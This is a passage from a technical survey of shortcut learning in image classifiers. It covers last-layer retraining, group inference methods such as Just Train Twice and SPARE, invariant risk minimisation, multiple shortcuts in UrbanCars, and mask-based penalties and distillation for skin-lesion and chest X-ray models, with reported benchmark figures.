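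Accuracy by group is more direct evidence of whether the network uses the background. In Le and colleagues' 2023 results, the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 23.7 points to 2.5 after the repair, and the corresponding gap for landbirds shrank from 13.1 to 4.2. The repaired network still encodes the background and probably still uses it a little, but far less than before.

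Mixed neurons are an obstacle when nothing else can cancel the unwanted part. In skin-lesion photographs, Le and colleagues found neurons that highlighted the lesion when it appeared alone but highlighted a coloured patch instead when the picture contained one. The repair kept some of these neurons, and a new last layer cannot restore information about the lesion that a neuron no longer passes on.

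### How much of the shortcut lies below the last layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes. They divided networks into six blocks of layers, the last being the final linear layer. They then trained pairs of networks on the same birds. One network in each pair was trained with random backgrounds, and the other with backgrounds that matched the bird in 127 of every 128 images and were random in the rest.

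To find out which blocks were responsible, Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from images with random backgrounds and the others from images with matching ones. All blocks learned at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours. These are the results for ResNet-18, tested on birds with random backgrounds. The two middle figures are calculated from the percentages they report.

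| Lower five blocks learned from | Last layer learned from | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random backgrounds | Random backgrounds | 2.1% |
| Random backgrounds | Matching backgrounds | about 2.2% |
| Matching backgrounds | Random backgrounds | about 7.4% |
| Matching backgrounds | Matching backgrounds | 18.2% |

The third row resembles a last-layer repair, because the features come from a network that learned the shortcut and the last layer learns from data without the shortcut. This removes about two thirds of the additional error. Across the four kinds of network that Tsoy and Konstantinov tested on Waterbirds, it removed between 67% and 80%. The rest remains because the lower blocks have lost some of the information about the bird. In ResNet-18, nearly all of this loss occurs in the block just below the last layer.

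The second row fits less well with the idea that the fault lies only in the last layer's weights. A last layer trained on images with matching backgrounds does almost no harm if the features below it were learned from images with random backgrounds. It gives the background too much weight only when the features make the background easy to use.

No single block was responsible for the shortcut. In another experiment, Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a digit indicating the class into the corner of small photographs. When only one block came from the network trained on these images and the rest came from training on clean images, the additional error was at most 10% of what the shortcut normally caused, and the other blocks largely compensated. Earlier blocks generally did more to encode the spurious feature and later blocks did more to lose the core feature, but the details varied. Networks encoded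 the digit relatively early, whereas in portraits they did more than half of their encoding of gender in the block just below the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that one layer-by-layer repair will suit every dataset and network.

The last layer in their hybrids was trained on a full training set along with the rest of the network, whereas the one in Kirichenko and colleagues' repair was trained on its own, on 500 images. The measurements are therefore a guide to what a new last layer can achieve, but they do not predict how well a particular repair will work.

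### When a new last layer is enough

A last-layer repair should work if the network still represents the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can separate from the shortcut. This is more likely if the network was pretrained on related images, or if the training set is large or includes at least a few exceptions to the shortcut. It is less likely if the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the two always occur together, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' stacked pictures, where the core feature is a car or truck and the shortcut is the digit above it.

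Changing the features a network extracts is harder. When an object's texture and shape conflict, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, and they classify by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this share to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The original features contained some shape information, but refitting the last layer was not enough to make the network classify mainly by shape.

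If the network discards the core feature before its last layer, a repair can use features from earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining more layers on the small balanced set is riskier. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers from scratch gave the same worst-group accuracy as retraining only the last one, 93.1%. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining the whole network from random weights gave 35.6%.

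A developer with a balanced set can try the repair, since fitting the last layer takes minutes. They need to hold out part of the set for testing, because they can't tell from the original training images whether the repair worked.

### Labels for all images or for a balanced set

Both approaches start with someone naming the shortcut, but the name need not be exact. In a test with portraits, Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO labels for whether each person wore lipstick instead of whether the person was a man or a woman, along with labels for four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training with the same strong penalty.

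Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling need background labels for all 4,795 training images, plus labels for the 1,199 validation images to choose the settings. Deep Feature Reweighting needs only the validation labels, and uses about 500 of those images to fit the last layer. It also needs access to the network's features, but not to its original training data. Methods that infer the groups need even fewer labels, and a later comparison in Berlin tested methods with only eight examples per group.

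A small balanced set can still take a lot of work to collect. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so at that rate someone would have to look through about 10,700 new photographs to find 125 of them. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their validation set only because they chose the backgrounds themselves. They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

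## The same photographs without background labels: inferring the groups

Group DRO requires a background label for each of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Without these labels, a developer can try to infer from a network's mistakes which images break the correlation.

Images and labels alone cannot show which feature is the shortcut, so methods that infer the groups also assume that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature. If this holds, a network early in training classifies typical images correctly and exceptions incorrectly, so the images it misclassifies are likely to be minority examples.

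Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the assumption on handwritten digits, 99% of which had the colour typical of their class. A network trained to recognise the digit correctly classified 50.3% of test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. During training, the loss on the 1% with other colours first rose, and began to fall only when the loss on the rest was close to zero. When they trained a network to recognise the colour instead, the correlation barely reduced accuracy, and the losses on the two kinds of image were nearly indistinguishable.

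The assumption therefore holds only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. It is less clear that the shortcut is easier in Waterbirds, where the bird can also serve as a shortcut for the background.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn the assumption into a procedure with two stages. The developer first trains a network in the standard way but stops after T epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the training images. The training images that this network misclassifies form the error set E. The developer then trains a second network on all the images, counting each image in E λ times:

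minimise over θ: λ · (sum of the losses in E) + (sum of the losses outside E).

If E contains 260 images and λ is 20, for example, those images count as 5,200, more than the other 4,535 combined. Training of the first network has to stop early because the network would eventually memorise the exceptions, which would leave E empty.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with standard training to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. Liu and colleagues used the true backgrounds afterwards to check what the error set contained. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported rates.

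| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70 | 38% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 139 | 13% |

The error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water, for which the correlation holds. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network gets these wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Just Train Twice therefore works partly by giving more weight to the rarer class, regardless of background.

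Which images represent each group in the error set hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. Keeping the set fixed matters more. Updating it every 10 epochs with the second network's own mistakes lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. They leave the reason open, but exceptions may drop out of the set as soon as the second network fits them and so lose the extra weight they still need.

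### Two networks at once, or one network after two epochs

Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at the same time. The first is meant to rely on the shortcut as much as possible. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1, so the network learns mostly from images it already classifies well.

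The second network weights each image by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B is the first network's loss on the image and L_D is its own. A waterbird on land with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and a landbird on land with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets 0.2. On coloured digits with 0.5% exceptions, accuracy on test images with unrelated colours rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, above the 59.7% that Nam and colleagues measured for Group DRO. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% for the method.

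Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, infer the groups from a network's outputs after only one or two epochs. They prove for a two-layer network that each feature's contribution to the output initially grows in proportion to its strength squared times its link with the class. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, the link is 500/1,000 = 0.5 for a waterbird's shape and (475 − 25)/1,000 = 0.45 for a water background. If the background is twice as strong a signal as the shape, it contributes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 and the shape contributes 0.5. A waterbird then scores 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 on water and 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 on land, so the two groups are easy to separate.

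Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs within each class and samples images from small clusters more often. It needs no second full training run. In their comparison, Just Train Twice took five to six times as long as standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from three sets of experiments, the most recent from Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

| | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Alavi |
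|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| SPARE | | 91.6% | |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 89.9% | 86.3% |

The gain from Just Train Twice ranges from 6.5 to 20.5 points, largely because the results for standard training differ so much.

All these methods include a detection step in training, but it only marks or weights images and does not name the cue. Someone can still look at the marked images and work out what they have in common, as people did with the horse heatmaps. Yang and colleagues did this with a subset of ImageNet in which nobody had identified a shortcut. They noticed that the network mistook many frogs for insects, and that one cluster of insect pictures showed insects on green leaves. Sampling the clusters more evenly raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

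### Group labels for choosing the settings

Just Train Twice uses no group labels during training, but the developer must choose T and λ. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on the 1,199 validation images, whose backgrounds they knew. Stopping the first network after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not. They then repeated the experiment and chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The third method in the table, CVaR DRO, continually shifts weight to the images with the highest current loss.

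| Worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |

Without group labels, all three methods scored below 72.6%, the figure standard training reached when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy. Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour long training and a weak weight penalty, which let networks memorise the exceptions. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar drop for methods that do use group labels in training.

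A few labels may be enough for Just Train Twice, which still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with half as many. A developer who has labels for the full validation set could instead use it to refit the last layer, which reached 92.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. In Alavi's comparison, refitting the last layer reached 92.2% and Just Train Twice 80.6%. Inferring the groups seems most useful when the labelled set is too small to train on.

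SPARE also requires choosing the epoch at which to cluster. On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose it by comparing the clusters with the groups in the validation set, though they only had to search the first two epochs. On the ImageNet subset, they inspected the clusters from four early epochs by eye.

### Blurring the training images of a finished model

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing an epoch by starting from a fully trained network. By then the loss is near zero on both typical images and exceptions. Kumar argues that the network classifies typical images by a rule that works for many of them but memorises the exceptions one by one, which should make its answers on the exceptions easier to change.

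The test blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. It needs two predictions per image and no threshold, because the outcome is binary. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but keeps the coarse layout and colours.

| Group | Training images | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
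| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group. Those 169 were 70.4% of all minority images but only 36.6% of the flagged images.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on the four resulting sets, sampling each set equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with standard training to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the sampling used the true groups.

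| Test accuracy | Standard training | Flagged images | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Landbirds on water gained only 3.2 points, although the test found them just as reliably. False alarms explain much of this. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, but only a third of the flagged landbirds are on water, because landbirds on land are so numerous that wrongly flagging 7.3% of them adds about 255 images. By this calculation, the new sampling raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 13%, but the share of landbirds on water only from 3.8% to about 9%. Sampling by the true groups would raise each to 25%.

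The new sampling also draws the two classes equally often, but this probably accounts for little of the gain. Balancing the classes alone hardly changed worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments (62.8%, compared with 62.6%).

Memorisation may not be the only reason the answers change. Blur removes details of the bird but leaves a lake or a forest recognisable, so the network may rely on the background instead. If so, the same blur would work poorly for a shortcut made of fine detail, such as the one in the defect detectors that Kauffmann and colleagues examined. Kumar tested one dataset with a single training run and did not vary the strength of the blur, so neither explanation has been tested much.

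For someone examining a finished model, this test is easier to run than Just Train Twice because it does not depend on how the network behaved earlier in training. But it requires the training images, because those are the only images the network has memorised.

### Several training environments

A developer may not know each image's background but may know its source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls these sources environments and gives the example of cow and camel pictures from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The difference indicates that pasture is not a stable sign of a cow, but the developer loses this information by mixing the two collections.

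Suppose the camels stand on sand equally often, the classes are the same size, and the animal's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in both countries. On the mixed data, landscape and shape are both 85% accurate. But a classifier that uses the landscape should be 80% confident in the first country and 90% in the second, while one that uses the shape should be 85% confident in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment, and in this example only the shape meets that condition.

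Testing every possible final classifier is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. Let Φ be the network and Rₑ its average loss in environment e. They multiply the network's output by a number w and measure how the loss would change if w moved away from 1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

For a classifier that predicts from the landscape with 85% confidence everywhere, the derivative is 0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second. For the classifier that uses the shape, the derivative is zero in both countries, so a large λ favours that classifier.

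IRM has a mixed record. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, with linear features, success can require more environments than there are spurious dimensions. With fewer, a classifier that uses only spurious features can achieve a lower training loss than the best invariant one. With non-linear features, IRM can behave like standard training on nearly all test examples unless the training environments roughly cover the possible ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can miss the invariant feature even in very simple problems and generalise worse than standard training. Its penalty measures only whether rescaling the output would help, a much weaker condition than the original. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than standard training on a version of the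 coloured digits with either of two ways of splitting the data into environments, while converting the images to greyscale solved the problem completely.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports small gains from IRM on coloured digits. With 500 training images, accuracy on test data with a different colour correlation was 69.0% for standard training, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. Someone who knows that colour is the shortcut can remove it, and with 500 images this helped far more than training on several environments with IRM.

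### How the environments must differ

Zhou and colleagues also ask when several environments contain enough information to identify the core features. In their model, each spurious feature equals the target multiplied by a number, plus noise, and that number may differ between environments. They require the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction, including mixtures of features.

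For example, suppose the spurious features are the background and a watermark, and these are their links with the label.

| Environment | Background | Watermark | Background minus watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both links change by the same amount between A and B, so the difference between the two features has a link of 0.6 in both environments. Selecting for stable features therefore cannot separate this mixture from a genuine property of the bird. More environments in which both links change equally would not help, but C shows that the mixture is not stable, because its link there is 0.8.

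The condition generally requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. It is sufficient for identifying the core features, except in unusual cases where effects cancel exactly. It is not always necessary, because fewer environments can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simple way. For example, a developer who knew that the bird, the background and the watermark were separate features could rule out the background and the watermark with A and B alone, because each link changes. But if the links are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features in this model.

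The developer also needs more data when the environments differ less. Under further assumptions, the number of images needed per environment grows as 1/γ², where γ measures the size of the differences, so halving the differences quadruples the number of images. Even with enough data, the problem may take too much computation to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve but no fast algorithm can, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and the result does not show that image datasets are among them.

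Their results on Waterbirds fit the theory only loosely. Worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 74% in what they call the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity one, but accuracy for standard training also rose, from 68% to 84%. The high-diversity setting has a much weaker shared correlation between background and bird, which would help any method.

### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, while UrbanCars, introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), has two. Its images show city cars and country cars on city or country backgrounds, with another object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the car in 95% of images. The object also matches the car in 95% of images, independently of the background, so both mismatch it in only 0.25%.

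The table gives accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set, followed by the change in percentage points for cars with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both.

| Method | Labels used in training | Accuracy | Background | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
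| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, T = 1 | None | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, T = 2 | None | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one of the cues, the network relied less on that cue and more on the other. Just Train Twice had the same problem, and which cue the network relied on more depended on when the first network stopped training. After one epoch of standard training, the network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of the validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. An error set from the first epoch therefore consists mainly of cars on unusual backgrounds, while one from the second epoch includes more cars beside unusual objects.

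Yang and colleagues report that SPARE reduced both gaps, to 5.3 and 3.1 points, and the gap for cars with both cues unusual to 8.9 points. These figures are inconsistent with the worst-group accuracy of 76.9% they report for the same dataset, which implies a gap of nearly 20 points.

Alavi explains that removing one shortcut can hurt when it was compensating for another. In a simple linear model, each cue adds its log-odds to the correct answer's score when it agrees with the label and subtracts them when it does not. Suppose the background matches the bird 95% of the time (log-odds 2.94), a watermark matches it 90% of the time (2.20), and the bird's shape is right 88% of the time (1.99). A waterbird on land with the usual watermark scores 1.99 + 2.20 − 2.94 = 1.25, so the classifier gets it right. If the classifier stops using the watermark, the score falls to 1.99 − 2.94 = −0.95, and it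 gets the bird wrong.

When the classifier stops using the watermark, the score in the worst case, where both cues are unusual, still rises from −3.15 to −0.95. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. The UrbanCars results for Group DRO fit this pattern, since labels for either cue reduced the gap for cars with both cues unusual.

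Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with these two shortcuts, replacing backgrounds or changing watermarks at random during training.

| Cue changed at random | Only background unusual | Only watermark unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues also found the problem in ImageNet, where nobody had deliberately added shortcuts. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training with altered textures, which reduces reliance on texture, slightly increased reliance on the watermark.

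Last Layer Ensemble mitigates shortcuts by training a separate last layer for each kind of image edit, such as a swapped background, and combining the layers according to which kind of change a test image seems to contain. On UrbanCars, the accuracy gaps shrank to 2.1 points for an unusual background, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut exist and be able to edit them.

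Alavi tried to automate this with a system that compares images that are difficult for the network with images it classifies confidently, describes the differences in words, and tests them by editing the images. On UrbanCars, the system identified both shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 94.1% when the system could choose from the benchmark's exact edits and 72.0% when an image generator made the edits, compared with 20.0% for standard training. Alavi attributes the gap between the first two results to the editing rather than to the search for shortcuts. Across the datasets where the true background was known, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check had changed the background.

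## Skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches: training a model to ignore a marked region

Balancing the groups works only if every group contains some images. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many benign lesions appear next to a coloured patch but no malignant lesion does, so the group of malignant lesions with patches is empty. A developer can instead mark the patch in each image where one appears and train the model not to use the marked area.

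### Patches beside benign lesions only

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 images of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. The coloured patches are colour calibration charts, and they appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46%). In this collection, every image with a patch shows a benign lesion, although the patch has nothing to do with the lesion itself.

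Nauta and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16, a standard pretrained image network, and then edited the test images. They removed patches with an inpainting model, which filled the gaps with plausible skin. They also pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, leaving out images where the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

| Test images | Correct before editing | Correct after editing |
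|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch removed | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 88.6% | 19.1% |

Filling the same areas of the malignant images with skin instead of a patch changed the predictions much less. The errors therefore came from the patch itself and not from hiding what was under it.

The patients most at risk are those with skin cancer whose photograph includes a patch. A clinic could place a colour chart beside a lesion before anyone knows the diagnosis, and this classifier would then miss about four out of five cancers. The shortcut also makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. It correctly classified 75.0% of all benign lesions, but only 53.7% of those without a patch. The shortcut explains only part of that gap, because the classifier still recognised 78.8% of the patched lesions as benign after the patch was removed. Lesions photographed with a patch are probably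 easier to identify as benign.

Removing a cue from the training data prevents a network from learning that the cue predicts the label, but it does not teach the network to ignore the cue. Nauta and colleagues removed the patches from the training images by inpainting and retrained the classifier, but adding patches to images of malignant lesions still lowered the share it detected from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suggest that the patches confused the new classifier because its training images had contained none.

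### Penalising the gradient inside a mask

The alternative is to keep the patches and penalise the network for using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a term for this to the loss:

L = −Σₙ log pₙ(correct class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the standard loss, where pₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k for image n. The last term is the usual penalty on the size of the weights θ. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when that pixel changes slightly. This penalty applies only to marked pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant pixel should be.

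For example, suppose a network computes the score x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is the brightness of a pixel in the patch, and converts this score into a 90% probability that the lesion is benign. With two classes, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to the score is 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8. The derivative with respect to x₂ is three times that, −2.4. The penalty squares this derivative, so the pixel adds 5.76 before multiplication by λ₁. If training reduces the weight on x₂ from 3 to 0.5 and the probability stays the same, the pixel adds 0.16.

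Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When masks marked the squares for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network reaches on ordinary digits. Because the shade matched the digit in every training image, reweighting the images could not have supplied the information that the masks did.

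Setting λ₁ is difficult when the validation images contain the same shortcut, because using the shortcut then raises validation accuracy. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their tests, missing this target by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

Only some images need masks. On tiny artificial pictures that either of two rules could classify, the network always learned the same rule without masks. It took about 1,000 masks (5% of the images) to make it switch to the other rule, but fifty were enough when every training batch included masked images.

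Ross and colleagues also describe a version without human masks. After training one network, the developer marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains a second network to avoid relying on them, and repeats the process. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. A person still has to choose among the resulting networks, because the procedure penalises core features and shortcuts alike.

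### Penalising the patch's contribution

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied a related penalty to the ISIC patches. Their method uses contextual decomposition, which follows a marked region S through the network and splits the output score into two parts:

g(x) = β_S(x) + γ_S(x)

Here β_S is the region's contribution to the score and γ_S is everything else. In the earlier example, the copyright tag accounted for 3.5 of the horse classifier's score of 6, so β_S would be 3.5 and γ_S would be 2.5. The training loss includes an added term, λ times the absolute difference between β_S and a target that the developer chooses. For the patches, the target is zero.

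The gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra memory. Contextual decomposition needs only the ordinary forward calculation, so a developer can freeze the early layers and fine-tune the rest with less computation. But on a small network with nothing frozen, Rieger and colleagues' contextual decomposition method was slower, taking 17.1 seconds for one pass over the digit images, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for standard training.

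Drawing thousands of masks by hand would be expensive, so the researchers used a program to generate them. It divided each photograph into areas of similar colour and marked those that differed substantially from what the researchers call the typical Caucasian skin tone. This works because the patches are brightly coloured, but on darker skin the same rule might mark the skin itself. Nauta and colleagues reused the masks but had to enlarge some that did not cover the whole patch.

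The table gives the AUC and the F1 score, the measures used earlier for the chest X-rays and the defect detectors.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Standard, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
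| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The improvement over standard training is small, and leaving out the patched images achieves about half of it. Leaving them out requires knowing which images have a patch, but not where the patch is. More importantly, the test set contains no malignant lesions with a patch, so these scores don't measure whether the penalty helps the patients most at risk, whose malignant lesions were photographed with a patch. Pasting patches into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, would test this.

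The gradient penalty did worse than no penalty. Rieger and colleagues conclude that it does not help with complex features, but because of memory limits they had to train it with small batches and could not search more widely for good settings. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty slightly outperformed their own method (99.0% against 97.2%).

Masks also work poorly for a cue that has no separate location. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour and swapped the colours in the test images. Standard training and the gradient penalty both resulted in 0.2% accuracy. Their own method penalised the contribution of individual pixels to make the network rely on shapes. It reached 31.0%, still far below normal accuracy. Other methods, including some tested in a later comparison in Berlin, penalise a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a concept.

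A mask also covers only the shortcut that someone has identified. By a rough count, a ruler appears in 13% of the malignant ISIC images and 5% of the benign ones, probably because doctors want to record the size of a lesion they believe is cancerous. Heatmaps suggested that the network relied on the ruler whether or not it was trained with the patch penalty.

### A teacher trained on clean images

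A developer who cannot outline the cue may still be able to collect a small set of images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a teacher network on such a set and use it to guide a student network, which learns from the larger, biased set. Training one network to match another's outputs is called distillation.

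Boland and colleagues attach probes that predict the diagnosis to several layers of each network. The student's loss is

L = L_standard + Σᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities from the student's and the teacher's probes at layer i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. Suppose the teacher's probe gives a 70% probability of disease. If the student's probe gives 99% because it has picked up a shortcut, the divergence is 0.31. If it gives 75%, the divergence is only 0.006.

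The teacher gives a probability for every image at several depths, using features it learned without the shortcut. Nobody has to draw masks or record which of the student's images contain the shortcut.

The researchers tested the method on 1,120 ISIC images and on 2,914 CheXpert chest X-rays labelled for collapsed lungs. They planted a cue in these images, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position. In the hardest setting, the cue appeared in every training image of one class and in none of the other. The teacher learned from 20% of the original images, without the planted cue, and the student from the rest. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the share of positive cases detected in images that followed the planted pattern and in images that broke it.

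| Images and cue | Trained without the cue | Standard training with the cue | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 13.1 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 2.0 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| X-rays, random square | 1.5 | 99.1 | 3.5 |
| Skin, noise | 40.9 | 100.0 | 6.8 |
| Skin, fixed square | 5.6 | 77.7 | 3.4 |
| Skin, random square | 5.0 | 84.4 | 7.4 |

On X-rays from another hospital, the students' AUC was between 0.733 and 0.763, about the same as for a network trained without the cue (0.737). Matching only the final outputs worked much less well, leaving a difference of 66.2 points for the fixed square in X-rays.

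Some of the benefit does not come from the teacher's knowledge. Boland and colleagues also trained a network without a teacher, pushing its intermediate probes towards a probability of 50% to keep them from becoming overconfident. On X-rays with the fixed square, this raised the AUC from 0.533 to 0.677, about two thirds of the improvement achieved with the teacher (0.747). Their main comparisons leave out the teacher's own scores, so it is hard to tell how much the student gains from the larger, biased dataset.

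The clean set can be small. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images still made the student considerably less biased. A teacher trained at another hospital also helped, but needed more images.

Boland and colleagues also tested an imperfectly clean teacher set by adding the cue to 5%, 10% or 15% of the teacher's positive X-rays and none of the negative ones. The cue's prevalence in the student's own data was 85%. With the randomly placed square, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even at 15%. With noise or a fixed square, it did noticeably worse at just 5%. A teacher can learn an easy cue from a few examples and pass it on, so Boland and colleagues advise removing the most conspicuous cues first, such as hospital logos and treatment devices. The developer must therefore still know which cues to look for. The method would not stop a skin classifier from relying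 on rulers if they were also more common beside malignant lesions in the teacher's images.

### When the explanation changes but the behaviour does not

Ross and colleagues' penalty uses the gradient both to detect reliance on the patch and to train the network, so training may change the gradient without reducing that reliance.

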